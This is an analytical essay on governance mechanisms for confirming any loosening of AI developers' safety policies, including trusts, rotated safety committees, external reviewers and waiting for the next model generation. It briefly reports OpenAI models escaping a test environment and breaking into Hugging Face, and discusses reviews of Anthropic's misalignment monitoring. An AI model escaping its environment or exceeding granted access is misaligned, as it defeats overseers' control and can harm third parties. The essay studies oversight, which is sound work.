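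The shared outlook doesn't have to be about safety. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's trust looks designed for good governance in general rather than AI safety. Shah runs a global health charity, and Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on defence and technology. Their backgrounds differ, but none of them made a career in AI safety research, which Anthropic lists among the trust's areas of expertise. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024. The present members could probably tell whether management had given honest reasons for loosening the policy. They would have more trouble judging whether a revised test for biological-weapons capability still caught the dangerous cases, and might need a technical adviser who did not work for Anthropic.

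Even excellent trustees can't replace the public judgement that an election allows. When a trust fills its own vacancy, three or four people choose in private. At Anthropic, the trustees have usually heard about the loosening already, because the board must consult them first. If they told the board in June that a change was fine, they are unlikely to choose a new trustee in September for opposing it.

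Anthropic could let an outside body choose a trustee without giving up the whole arrangement. For instance, a scientific academy could fill one of the five trustee positions, and that trustee could have the right to demand a public explanation for any loosening of the safety policy. One outsider can't outvote the other four, but the lock-in described above would be weaker because the majority couldn't choose every successor.

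### Letting trustees vote on the change

Waiting for new trustees to choose new directors is slow, and in 2026 it would have changed nothing. Anthropic could make the trust a more effective check by asking the trustees to vote on the loosening themselves. People who hold no shares would then make the second decision, an arrangement similar to the recusal rules that Vermeule describes. Their decision wouldn't depend on a vacancy, the designated seat or how the trust's directors voted. The policy already requires the trust's approval for certain Risk Reports, so this would extend an existing power.

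Waiting for a trustee's term to end first would achieve little, since the other trustees can renew it. A shorter pause of perhaps two months would give the trustees time to take technical advice and read public comments. It would also help if the trust published the advice it gave before the board's first vote, so that outsiders could see whether the trustees had changed their minds and why. Like a binding shareholder vote, the requirement would have to be in Anthropic's charter to be secure.

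OpenAI could do something similar by giving the second vote to the Foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board. Stokel-Walker names only Kolter and Christiano in that position. If the rule required both to agree, either could block a loosening, but if one resigned, the other would decide alone. The Foundation would need several more such directors before their approval could carry much weight.

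## Reconfirmation by a changed safety committee

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two OpenAI Foundation directors who are not on the company's board, both sit on the smaller Safety and Security Committee (SSC). A committee of this kind could vote twice on a loosening of the safety policy. After the committee first approved the change, the developer would publish it. The change would then lapse unless the committee approved the same text again after newcomers had taken a stated share of its seats, perhaps a third or a half.

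Changing a committee is less disruptive than changing a whole board, and committee members can specialise in safety. But they usually owe their seats to the people they are supposed to check.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The SSC began much like a management committee. On 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) named its nine members: five senior employees and four directors, one of whom was the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August, when he also became a director (OpenAI, 2024).

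In September the company reorganised the committee. Altman, the employees and the first chair, Bret Taylor, were no longer on it. Kolter now chaired it, and the other members were Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the SSC and the full board could now delay a release over safety concerns. The same four seem to have served for the next two years. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Christiano and announced no departures.

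The committee's strongest powers appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI about its restructuring. It places the SSC in the Foundation instead of the company and confirms that the committee can halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company must also give the SSC "an effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. In these decisions, members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

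The SSC has used those powers. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested two delays and met no pushback, according to a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring. He also said the committee's requests for more data had delayed other models. OpenAI has not published the dates of these requests or the reasons for them.

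If OpenAI weakened a threshold, the SSC could still halt the release of each model that relied on the change. But the committee would have to act every time, whereas a loosening that required a confirming vote would fail if members did nothing.

It is harder to tell whether the SSC can veto a change to the safety policy itself. In 2024 OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework "approved by the Safety and Security Committee". The Preparedness Framework lets management make changes without the board's approval, though the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, only has managers present material updates to the SSC "for oversight". It also lets OpenAI publish an update up to 30 days after making it. The approval right in the memorandum might cover such changes, but its scope depends on a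 contract that OpenAI has not made public. A developer that wanted a confirming vote would have to require one explicitly and publish the change before the vote.

The Foundation's board presumably appoints and removes the SSC's members, since boards normally control their own committees. If so, Altman has about one vote in eleven on who sits on the committee, because OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors in June 2026, including him, and three more had joined by September. The memorandum sets no terms for SSC members or grounds for removing them. It made Kolter chair on the day the restructuring closed, but the board could replace him with any other director who is not on the company's board. The memorandum requires the Foundation to notify the attorney general before materially changing the SSC's authority, but not before changing its members. The conditions in the Delaware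 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) include advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover replacing the whole committee.

### Committees that management appoints

OpenAI has another safety committee inside the company, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders who review test results and recommend what safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on releases and on changes to the framework. He can also decide without waiting for the SAG.

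SAG members serve one-year terms, so on paper the group could meet a turnover quota every year. But the chief executive or a designee appoints all the members, including the chair, and can reappoint them without limit. The chair makes any final decision the SAG needs, so replacing the chair alone could change the group's recommendation. If the SAG held the confirming vote, management would in effect be confirming its own proposal.

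Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council analyses the risks of very capable AI and recommends safety measures. In April 2025, the company said that Shane Legg, one of its co-founders, led the council. Google DeepMind's safety framework has listed the council among the bodies that may review the company's response when a model reaches a risk threshold. The company does not seem to publish the names of the council's members, their terms or the rules for removing them.

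| | OpenAI's SSC | OpenAI's SAG | Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints and removes members? | Presumably the Foundation's board | The chief executive or a designee appoints them, with no published rule on removal | Apparently the company |
| Are terms fixed? | None published | One year, renewable | None published |
| Who has joined or left? | Christiano joined in September 2026 | Not public | Not public |
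| Does it vote on changes to the safety policy? | Possibly, under an unpublished contract | No, it recommends | No published vote |

Of the three, only the SSC could plausibly hold a confirming vote without major changes. It is at least one step removed from management, although three of its five members also sit on the company's board.

### How much turnover, and how fast

A few newcomers may not be enough to stop a loosening, as on the seven-member board in the earlier example. If all five SSC members had approved it, blocking it would take three newcomers. A developer that did not want to replace so many people could require majorities of both the whole committee and the newcomers. If there were two newcomers, each would have a veto.

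The rule also has to fix the number of seats. When Christiano joined the SSC, a fifth of its members were new, although no existing member had given up a vote. A board that wanted a loosening confirmed could add two supporters to a committee of four and meet a quota of one third new members.

Fixed, staggered terms would prevent anyone from choosing a convenient moment for the turnover. If terms last *T* years and end at even intervals, a share *s* of the seats gets new members within about *s* × *T* years. On a committee of six with three-year terms, one term would end every six months. A third of the seats would have new members six to twelve months after a first vote, and half would after twelve to eighteen months. Six-year terms would double these waits.

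This is a problem because long terms help make members independent. A member with a single six-year term has little to gain from pleasing the company, unlike one hoping for renewal next spring. But with six-year terms, a one-third quota could delay a loosening by two years, far longer than the gaps between Anthropic's revisions in 2026.

A standing pool could provide fresh members faster. Ten people might hold six-year terms, with a lottery assigning five of them to the first vote on each proposal and the other five to a confirming vote a month or two later. Everyone voting the second time would be new to the decision, and nobody would have to leave. The developer would have to find ten qualified people with no financial stake in it, twice as many as the SSC has now, and trust them all with confidential test results. Unlike an election, a lottery doesn't let selectors choose members with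 the proposal in mind, which may be an advantage here because the selectors may be the ones who want the loosening.

### Staggered terms at the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank's six-member Executive Board has used staggered terms since 1998. National leaders appoint its members for eight years and cannot reappoint them. The first members were appointed for between four and eight years so that their terms would not all end at once.

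The governments that appoint these members cannot dismiss them. Under the bank's statute, only the EU's Court of Justice can retire a member early, and only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. The request must come from the Executive Board or from the Governing Council, which also includes the heads of the national central banks. The statute is part of the EU treaties, so all member states would have to agree to change this rule.

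A similar rule protects the national central bank governors. In 2018, Latvia suspended its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, during a corruption investigation. The court annulled the suspension the following year because Latvia had not given it enough evidence of misconduct.

An AI developer can't give its committee members treaty protection, but it could put similar terms in its charter. The charter could define cause for removal narrowly and let an outside arbitrator decide whether it existed. Disagreement about the safety policy would not count as cause, and neither would a vague charge such as "loss of confidence", which a board could bring against anyone who voted no.

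### Packing the committee

Even with secure terms, seats will come up, and a management that wants a loosening confirmed could look for new members who already agree with it. This would be easy at the SAG. The Foundation's board makes it harder at the SSC, but that board may be becoming more commercial. In July 2026 it gained two chief executives from finance, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Neither appears to sit on the SSC, but either could fill a future vacancy there.

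Christiano's appointment is evidence that the committee was not simply packed with reliable yes votes. On joining, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over the next three years. But in July, before he joined, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That embarrassment gave the Foundation an unusually strong reason to appoint a respected critic, and it may not have the same reason when the next seat opens.

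The best protection is to divide the choice of new members. An outside body, such as a scientific academy, could propose three candidates for each vacancy, and the Foundation could appoint one. Management then could not put forward its own candidate or wait for a friendly one, and the academy could not force a particular person on the Foundation. Candidates should also disclose any advice they have given the company on the proposal.

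The duty to consider only the mission would prevent few votes except those openly based on stockholders' returns. A member could sincerely believe that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals to fulfil its mission, and so vote for a looser safety policy that is also profitable.

### Replacing members early

A quota for new members can even give management a reason to remove its critics. Suppose the committee approves a loosening by 3 votes to 2, and the rule requires two new members before the confirming vote. If management can replace the two opponents with supporters, it meets the quota and the vote becomes 5 to 0. Without the quota, the loosening would still have passed 3 to 2, but the committee would have kept two critics for the next decision.

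A board can change a committee quickly. In September 2024, less than four months after the SSC was founded, two of its four members were not original members. The reorganisation would have met a 50% quota for new members. It probably made the committee more independent, because the chief executive and his subordinates left it, but a purge could also satisfy a rule that counted only new members.

The remedy is to count only seats that change hands at the scheduled end of a term. If a member leaves early for any reason, the successor would serve out the rest of the term and count as an existing member for the quota. Management could then still gain a vote by forcing someone out, but it would not gain a newcomer toward the quota.

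No rule completely prevents pressure to resign. In 2011 the choice of Mario Draghi as president of the European Central Bank left its Executive Board with two Italians and no French member. France wanted a seat, and the other Italian, Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, left at the end of the year, about 17 months before his term expired. Governments could not dismiss him, but they could make it awkward for him to stay. A company could reduce this danger with a rule that if a member resigns while a loosening is pending, the seat stays empty until the confirming vote and counts as a vote against.

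### Stalling the turnover

Opponents of a loosening could also misuse the rule. If the committee can't vote until it has new members, whoever controls appointments can block a justified change by appointing nobody. Governments left one seat on the European Central Bank's Executive Board empty for more than six months in 2012, partly because the European Parliament objected to an all-male board.

A vacancy on the committee raises the same difficulty as an empty trust seat on Anthropic's board. Counting it as a vote against rewards opponents for leaving it unfilled, while ignoring it may help supporters. If the old member stays until a successor arrives, the committee keeps working but never meets its quota. A developer could avoid choosing among these options by setting a 60-day deadline, after which the outside body would fill the seat from its own list if the usual appointer had not filled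 it.

Deadlines seem to help. OpenAI's agreements with the two states gave it one year from October 2025 to have a second Foundation director who was not on the company's board. Ten months later it still did not have one, according to Not For Private Gain, and Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline.

Delay can be harmful even when nobody is stalling. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level, until it has specified suitable safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework because a new model, Astra, was approaching that level in cybersecurity. Specifying those safeguards would fill an obvious gap, but it would also count as a loosening because it would permit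 development that the old text forbade. Under a rule requiring two new members out of five, Christiano's arrival in September would not have been enough, and the gap would have remained until another member left.

Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and later classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, but had still not updated its framework in September. OpenAI did announce new safeguards, so the pause had some value. But the episode suggests that a developer facing a slow amendment rule might act before it amends the text.

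An emergency exception would reduce that temptation. The existing committee could unanimously approve a loosening for 90 days, after which the loosening would lapse unless a changed committee confirmed it. The exception should not be renewable, since a developer under constant pressure could otherwise declare an emergency every quarter.

### The cost of losing experienced members

Turnover would hurt a small specialist committee more than a large parliament. From September 2024 until Christiano joined, Kolter was the only machine learning researcher on the SSC. If a quota had removed him, a technology executive, a general and a lawyer would have had to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities still worked. All three have useful skills, including Nakasone's knowledge of cybersecurity, but none could easily have replaced Kolter.

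A simple calculation can help show when replacing experienced members is worth the loss in accuracy. Suppose each of five experienced members judges a loosening correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of them is then right about 84% of the time. Replacing two of them with newcomers who are right only 55% of the time lowers that figure to 75%.

However, people who have worked together for years may not judge independently. If all five members always vote alike, the committee is right 70% of the time, no better than one member alone. Replacing three of them with independent newcomers who are right 60% of the time would raise the figure to 72%, even though each newcomer is a worse judge than the person who left. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that turnover helps a committee whose members think alike and harms one whose members still argue.

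The committee can keep some of the knowledge it would otherwise lose when members leave. Departing members could advise it without a vote, and newcomers could attend meetings for a few months before their terms begin. Reserving seats for technical specialists would ensure that another specialist replaced Kolter when his term ended.

Newcomers also need frank answers from the staff who test the models, but management controls those jobs. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report in August 2026 that it had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed severe risks. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter to the SSC and the SAG, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI's handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their account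 is disputed, but if it is even partly right, a new committee member might hear less from the staff than Kolter did in 2024.

The SSC could rely less on company employees if it had its own staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The memorandum obliges the company to supply the services and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The Foundation could therefore hire a few technical staff and insist that the company give them access to its models.

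## A fresh external review

A committee with few technical staff could get outside help. After the board's first vote, the developer would publish the proposed loosening and give an independent organisation the evidence behind it. The board would vote again after that organisation reported. No director would have to step down, but the board would hear from someone who doesn't work for the people who proposed the change.

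### Advice, answers and vetoes

If a reviewer only advises, the same board stays in charge, and the directors can confirm the loosening without comment. The review then works only if it changes their minds. In the earlier example of a seven-member board, each of the five supporters had a one-in-five chance of switching, and the confirming vote failed about 26% of the time. If a good review doubled each supporter's chance of switching to two in five, the vote would fail about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the whole board were replaced with people who vote at random. The calculation assumes that directors decide separately, but directors who read and discuss the same report would probably move together.

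The developer could also require its board to answer the reviewer publicly before voting. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 similarly requires the government to publish its reasons if it sets a carbon budget at a different level from the one its advisory committee recommended. Ministers still decide, but voters can compare their reasons with the advice. A board's published answers would help trustees and shareholders judge the directors in the same way.

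With a veto, the loosening lapses unless the reviewer agrees. This is the only one of the three arrangements that changes who decides.

| | Advice | Duty to answer | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides the second time? | The same board | The same board | The board and the reviewer, who must both agree |
| What can an objection do? | Persuade directors | Persuade directors and make them publish reasons | Stop the change |
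| What if the reviewer never reports? | The board can go ahead | The board can go ahead, unless the rule makes it wait | The change lapses |

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Section 3.6 of the Responsible Scaling Policy provides for outside review of Risk Reports. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to at least one full review if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't tell whether to agree with it. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D). The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions go that far. In other cases Anthropic says it will "work toward" outside review, which it calls an experiment.

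The board can change the first condition by amending the threshold, as it did in July 2026. Under the new wording, Anthropic would not consider the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" crossed if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if it estimated progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic argued that such a trend might well continue rather than speed up, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. This is reasonable, but any vote that narrows the threshold also narrows the cases in which outside review is mandatory.

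The trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can request a review even when neither condition holds. It must also approve the choice of reviewers. The review it requests can be public or private, and only the trustees would learn the findings of a private one.

Reviewers doing a full review see much more than the public. Anthropic may withhold from them only what the law requires or what it must keep back to protect its legal rights, and it says sensitivity alone is not a good enough reason. It may divide the report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one. Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree, what would reduce the risks further, and whether the public redactions are justified. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like,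 including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

The timing weakens the review as a check. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By the time the board and the trust get a report, the chief executive and the RSO have normally approved it and settled any plans for development or release. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this. The policy doesn't oblige anyone to reply to the reviewer.

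The conflict-of-interest rules are fairly strict about financial interests. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have family ties, romantic relationships or shared homes with anyone at Anthropic. The policy does not rule out friendships or former relationships. It says reviewers should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success, so they could still depend on them heavily.

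None of this applies to a change in the policy itself. The amendment clause requires no outside review, and the yearly third-party check covers only compliance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on recent policy changes, including the revised thresholds for AI R&D and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A reviewer of the report could object to those changes, but only after they had taken effect. For section 3.6 to provide an intervening event, Anthropic would have to send reviewers the proposed amendment and hold a second board vote after they report.

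### METR's October 2026 review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July 2026. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The estimate rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment was very unlikely to be both pervasive and unknown to the company, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knew about.

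Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

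For anyone deciding whether to loosen a safety policy, the reasons behind a risk rating matter more than the rating. Suppose Anthropic had proposed to relax its monitoring because the risk was low. A director who read only METR's conclusion would have found support for the change without learning from the reasoning that the low rating depended little on the monitoring, that the monitoring was already weak, and that the rating might not hold for the next, more capable model.

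This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, a much broader power than section 3.6 gives it over a full review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes that didn't alter any conclusion.

The review came out on 20 October, more than nine weeks after the report and too late to affect the decisions the report described. Anthropic does not appear to have attributed any later decision to it. Earlier reviews had a visible effect on Anthropic's documents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public text along the lines of the later version. In May, METR (2026) found that the R&D section of the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion,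 and again expected a revised text. Anthropic may have improved its arguments without changing any decisions. Still, METR (2026) received a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for the March review, and staff answering that many questions may well find weaknesses in their own case.

A review can also miss problems outside its scope. METR's reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated R&D, but The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. It was that, for eleven months, Anthropic had not run its filters for biological-weapons misuse on 133 million contractor chats. For a confirming vote, someone other than the proposers should therefore choose the reviewer's questions.

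### Reviewers inside the companies

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and internal tools. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements in mid-November with four embedded assessors, including METR.

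| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who are they? | Six METR employees | Teams from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What can they see? | Roughly what an employee can | What falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| Who decides whether to publish? | METR, with no company veto | The assessors |
| What can the company do? | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

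Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. But Anthropic's power to redact matters a lot, as METR's first reports under high access showed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), stated that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the important evidence it had to leave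 out.

Such redactions would do little harm to a second vote by the board, because directors can read the full version. They would be a bigger problem for outsiders, who would have to take METR's word for its conclusions. OpenAI also has the right to request delays, so if the board had to vote on a fixed date, the company could ask to delay the review until after the vote. A rule could prevent this by postponing the vote until the review is published.

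Outside auditors may soon be standard at the largest developers. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they have standards to audit against. An auditor of internal controls could check whether a developer followed its amendment procedure, which is much easier than judging whether the amendment was wise.

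### What makes a review fresh

A review can be fresh because it uses evidence the board didn't have at its first vote, or because the reviewers haven't judged the matter before and so have no earlier opinion to defend.

METR's work for Anthropic has often been fresh in the first sense but is becoming less so in the second. METR's *Updates* page lists reviews of Anthropic's reports in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026. The first of these, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), also agreed that the risk was low. METR was an early supporter of responsible scaling policies too. In September 2023, a week after Anthropic adopted its own, METR explained why it found them promising. That early support could make METR quicker to defend such policies against loosening, or slower to admit that one isn't working.

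Company auditors face the same problem, and many countries make them rotate. Some rules require the accounting firm to change the partner who leads the audit, while others require the company to change firms. The closest equivalents for AI would be changing the lead reviewer within METR and replacing METR with another organisation.

The evidence on changing partners is mixed. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) studied China, where partners had to step down after five years, using data outsiders can rarely see on how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. The first-year increase fits the idea that a new reviewer notices errors the previous one missed. The departing partner probably took more care because a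 successor was about to examine the same accounts.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used data from the American audit regulator to follow partners at many listed companies, where the limit is also five years. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that audits improved after a new partner took over. New partners did spend more hours on the audit than partners late in their terms.

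Replacing the whole firm seems to cost more. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) examined Italy, where listed companies had to change audit firms every nine years. In their first year, incoming firms worked 17% more hours than normal and charged 16% less, but they later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. Audited earnings were of lower quality in a new firm's first three years than in later years.

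These results apply only partly to AI review. Auditors check accounts against detailed rules that all firms share, so a newcomer already knows most of what the job requires. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI reviewers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised, verifiable claims. A new reviewing organisation would therefore probably need longer to become useful. If Anthropic kept revising its policy at its 2026 pace, it would make many revisions before a reviewer with a three-year learning period had learned the job.

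The Chinese result suggests a less disruptive option. A developer could keep its experienced reviewer and tell it that a different organisation will examine the same evidence a few months later. This would give the first reviewer a reason to be careful without losing the knowledge it had built up. For a particularly important loosening, the second organisation could report before the confirming vote.

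### Should a reviewer have a veto?

A qualified external reviewer has technical knowledge, which most trustees and directors lack, and owns no shares in the developer, unlike most employees with that knowledge. If the reviewer had to approve a loosening, the confirming vote would no longer depend on people who profit from the change.

A veto also gives the developer a reason to share information. A company that needs only advice can withhold an awkward test result with little consequence, but a reviewer whose approval is required can refuse until it has seen the result. Financial auditors already have a similar power, since the US Securities and Exchange Commission does not normally accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor concludes that they break accounting rules.

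Reviewers make mistakes, so the value of a veto depends on how good their judgement is. Suppose 10 out of 100 proposed loosenings would be harmful, and the reviewer blocks 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. It would stop 8 harmful changes and 18 harmless ones. The veto would be worthwhile if letting through a harmful change did more than 2.25 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one (18/8 = 2.25). That seems likely when the harm could be catastrophic. But if the reviewer's judgement were no better than a coin toss, it would stop 5 harmful changes and 45 harmless ones, and the developer could do just as well by rejecting half of its proposals at random. Cotra's doubts about the science suggest that on some questions reviewers may be closer to the coin toss.

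The rule would also have to say whether the reviewer should decide if a loosening is safe or if the company has shown it to be safe. In the October review, METR thought that Anthropic's conclusion was probably right but that its evidence was inadequate. If the same had been true of a proposed loosening, a reviewer answering the first question might have approved it, while a reviewer answering the second would have refused. Requiring the company to show that the change is safe fits the purpose of a confirming vote better, but with today's methods it might block almost every loosening.

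External reviewers also need to be accountable. Nobody elects METR, and a reviewer will get more blame for approving something that leads to disaster than for delaying a useful model, so it has a reason to refuse when in doubt. Someone needs to be able to replace a reviewer that uses its veto badly. If the company's management can do this, though, the reviewer has a reason to say yes. The trust's power to approve reviewers helps at the start of an engagement, but section 3.6 doesn't specify who can end one.

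*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) made a similar complaint a month before METR's team got its new access, arguing that METR was not independent enough, had too few staff and held no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. It quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It also noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. Anthropic's later promise not to veto METR's reports was an improvement, but METR's access still depends on Anthropic's agreement.

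Money may be less of a problem than access. In August 2026 METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can probably risk annoying a developer. But it can't assess an unreleased model that the developer won't show it. A reviewer with a veto could at least withhold approval if it lost access, provided the company couldn't simply appoint another reviewer.

Replacements would be hard to find, because the field is small. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. If several developers gave METR a veto, a few dozen people could delay much of the industry, and each developer would worry about what METR had learned from its rivals. If each developer chose its own reviewer instead, it could look for a lenient one.

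A more limited power would avoid some of these problems. If the reviewer objected to a loosening, the board would have to publish an answer, and the change would lapse unless the trustees also approved it. The reviewer would supply the technical judgement that the trustees lack, and the trustees, who own no shares and have a formal duty to the company's mission, would make the final decision. The developer should set the reviewer's term before it proposes the change and let only the trustees end it early. Otherwise management could dismiss a critical reviewer and ask for another fresh review.

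## Waiting for the next model generation

An external reviewer can examine only the models a developer already has, but a loosened safety policy will mostly govern models that don't exist yet. A developer could therefore use its next generation of models as the intervening event. It is going to build those models anyway, so it wouldn't need to find new directors or organise a ballot.

### Two rules

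Under a training-start rule, the board votes once, and the loosening applies only to models whose training begins after that vote. Older models stay under the old policy for as long as the company offers them. This is close to the American rule on congressional pay, where a change is also valid at once but takes effect later, without further approval.

Under a second-vote rule, which follows the Swedish pattern, the loosening stays pending while the company trains and evaluates its next generation of models. The board then reviews the new results and votes on the same text a second time. The loosening lapses unless the board approves it again.

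The same directors decide under both rules, and the same people choose those directors, so any benefit has to come from new information or from separating the policy change from the product that prompted it.

A training-start rule, under which a loosened policy covers only models whose training begins after the change, works well at separating the change from models already in development. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in version 2.2 of its policy on 14 May 2025, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. A training-start rule would have held Opus 4 to the earlier wording, so nobody could have gained from the change through that model, whether or not anyone wanted it for that reason.

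But the rule oddly applies the looser policy to the newest and most capable models, while older and weaker ones stay under the strict policy. It also doesn't fit commitments that aren't about a particular model, such as how many employees may read an unredacted Risk Report. And it provides little new information, because the looser policy already covers the next model before anyone can test it.

The second-vote rule gives directors better information. Suppose a director thinks a loosening has a 20% chance of being harmful, and suppose tests on the next model would raise an alarm 60% of the time if the loosening is harmful and 10% of the time if it isn't. An alarm would raise the director's estimate to 60% (0.12/0.20), and no alarm would lower it to 10% (0.08/0.80). With weaker tests that raise an alarm 30% of the time if the loosening is harmful and 20% of the time if it isn't, the estimate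 would move only to 27% after an alarm or 18% without one.

Some tests may be getting weaker in this sense. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Other questions may take much longer than one generation to answer. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If that is right, the second vote on a loosening that depends on solving alignment would take place with the main question still open.

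### Do the deciders know whom the change will favour?

As with congressional pay, a delay works as a veil only if the people deciding can't tell who will gain. Waiting for a new model adds little such uncertainty, because the company's managers choose the next model's size, purpose and launch date.

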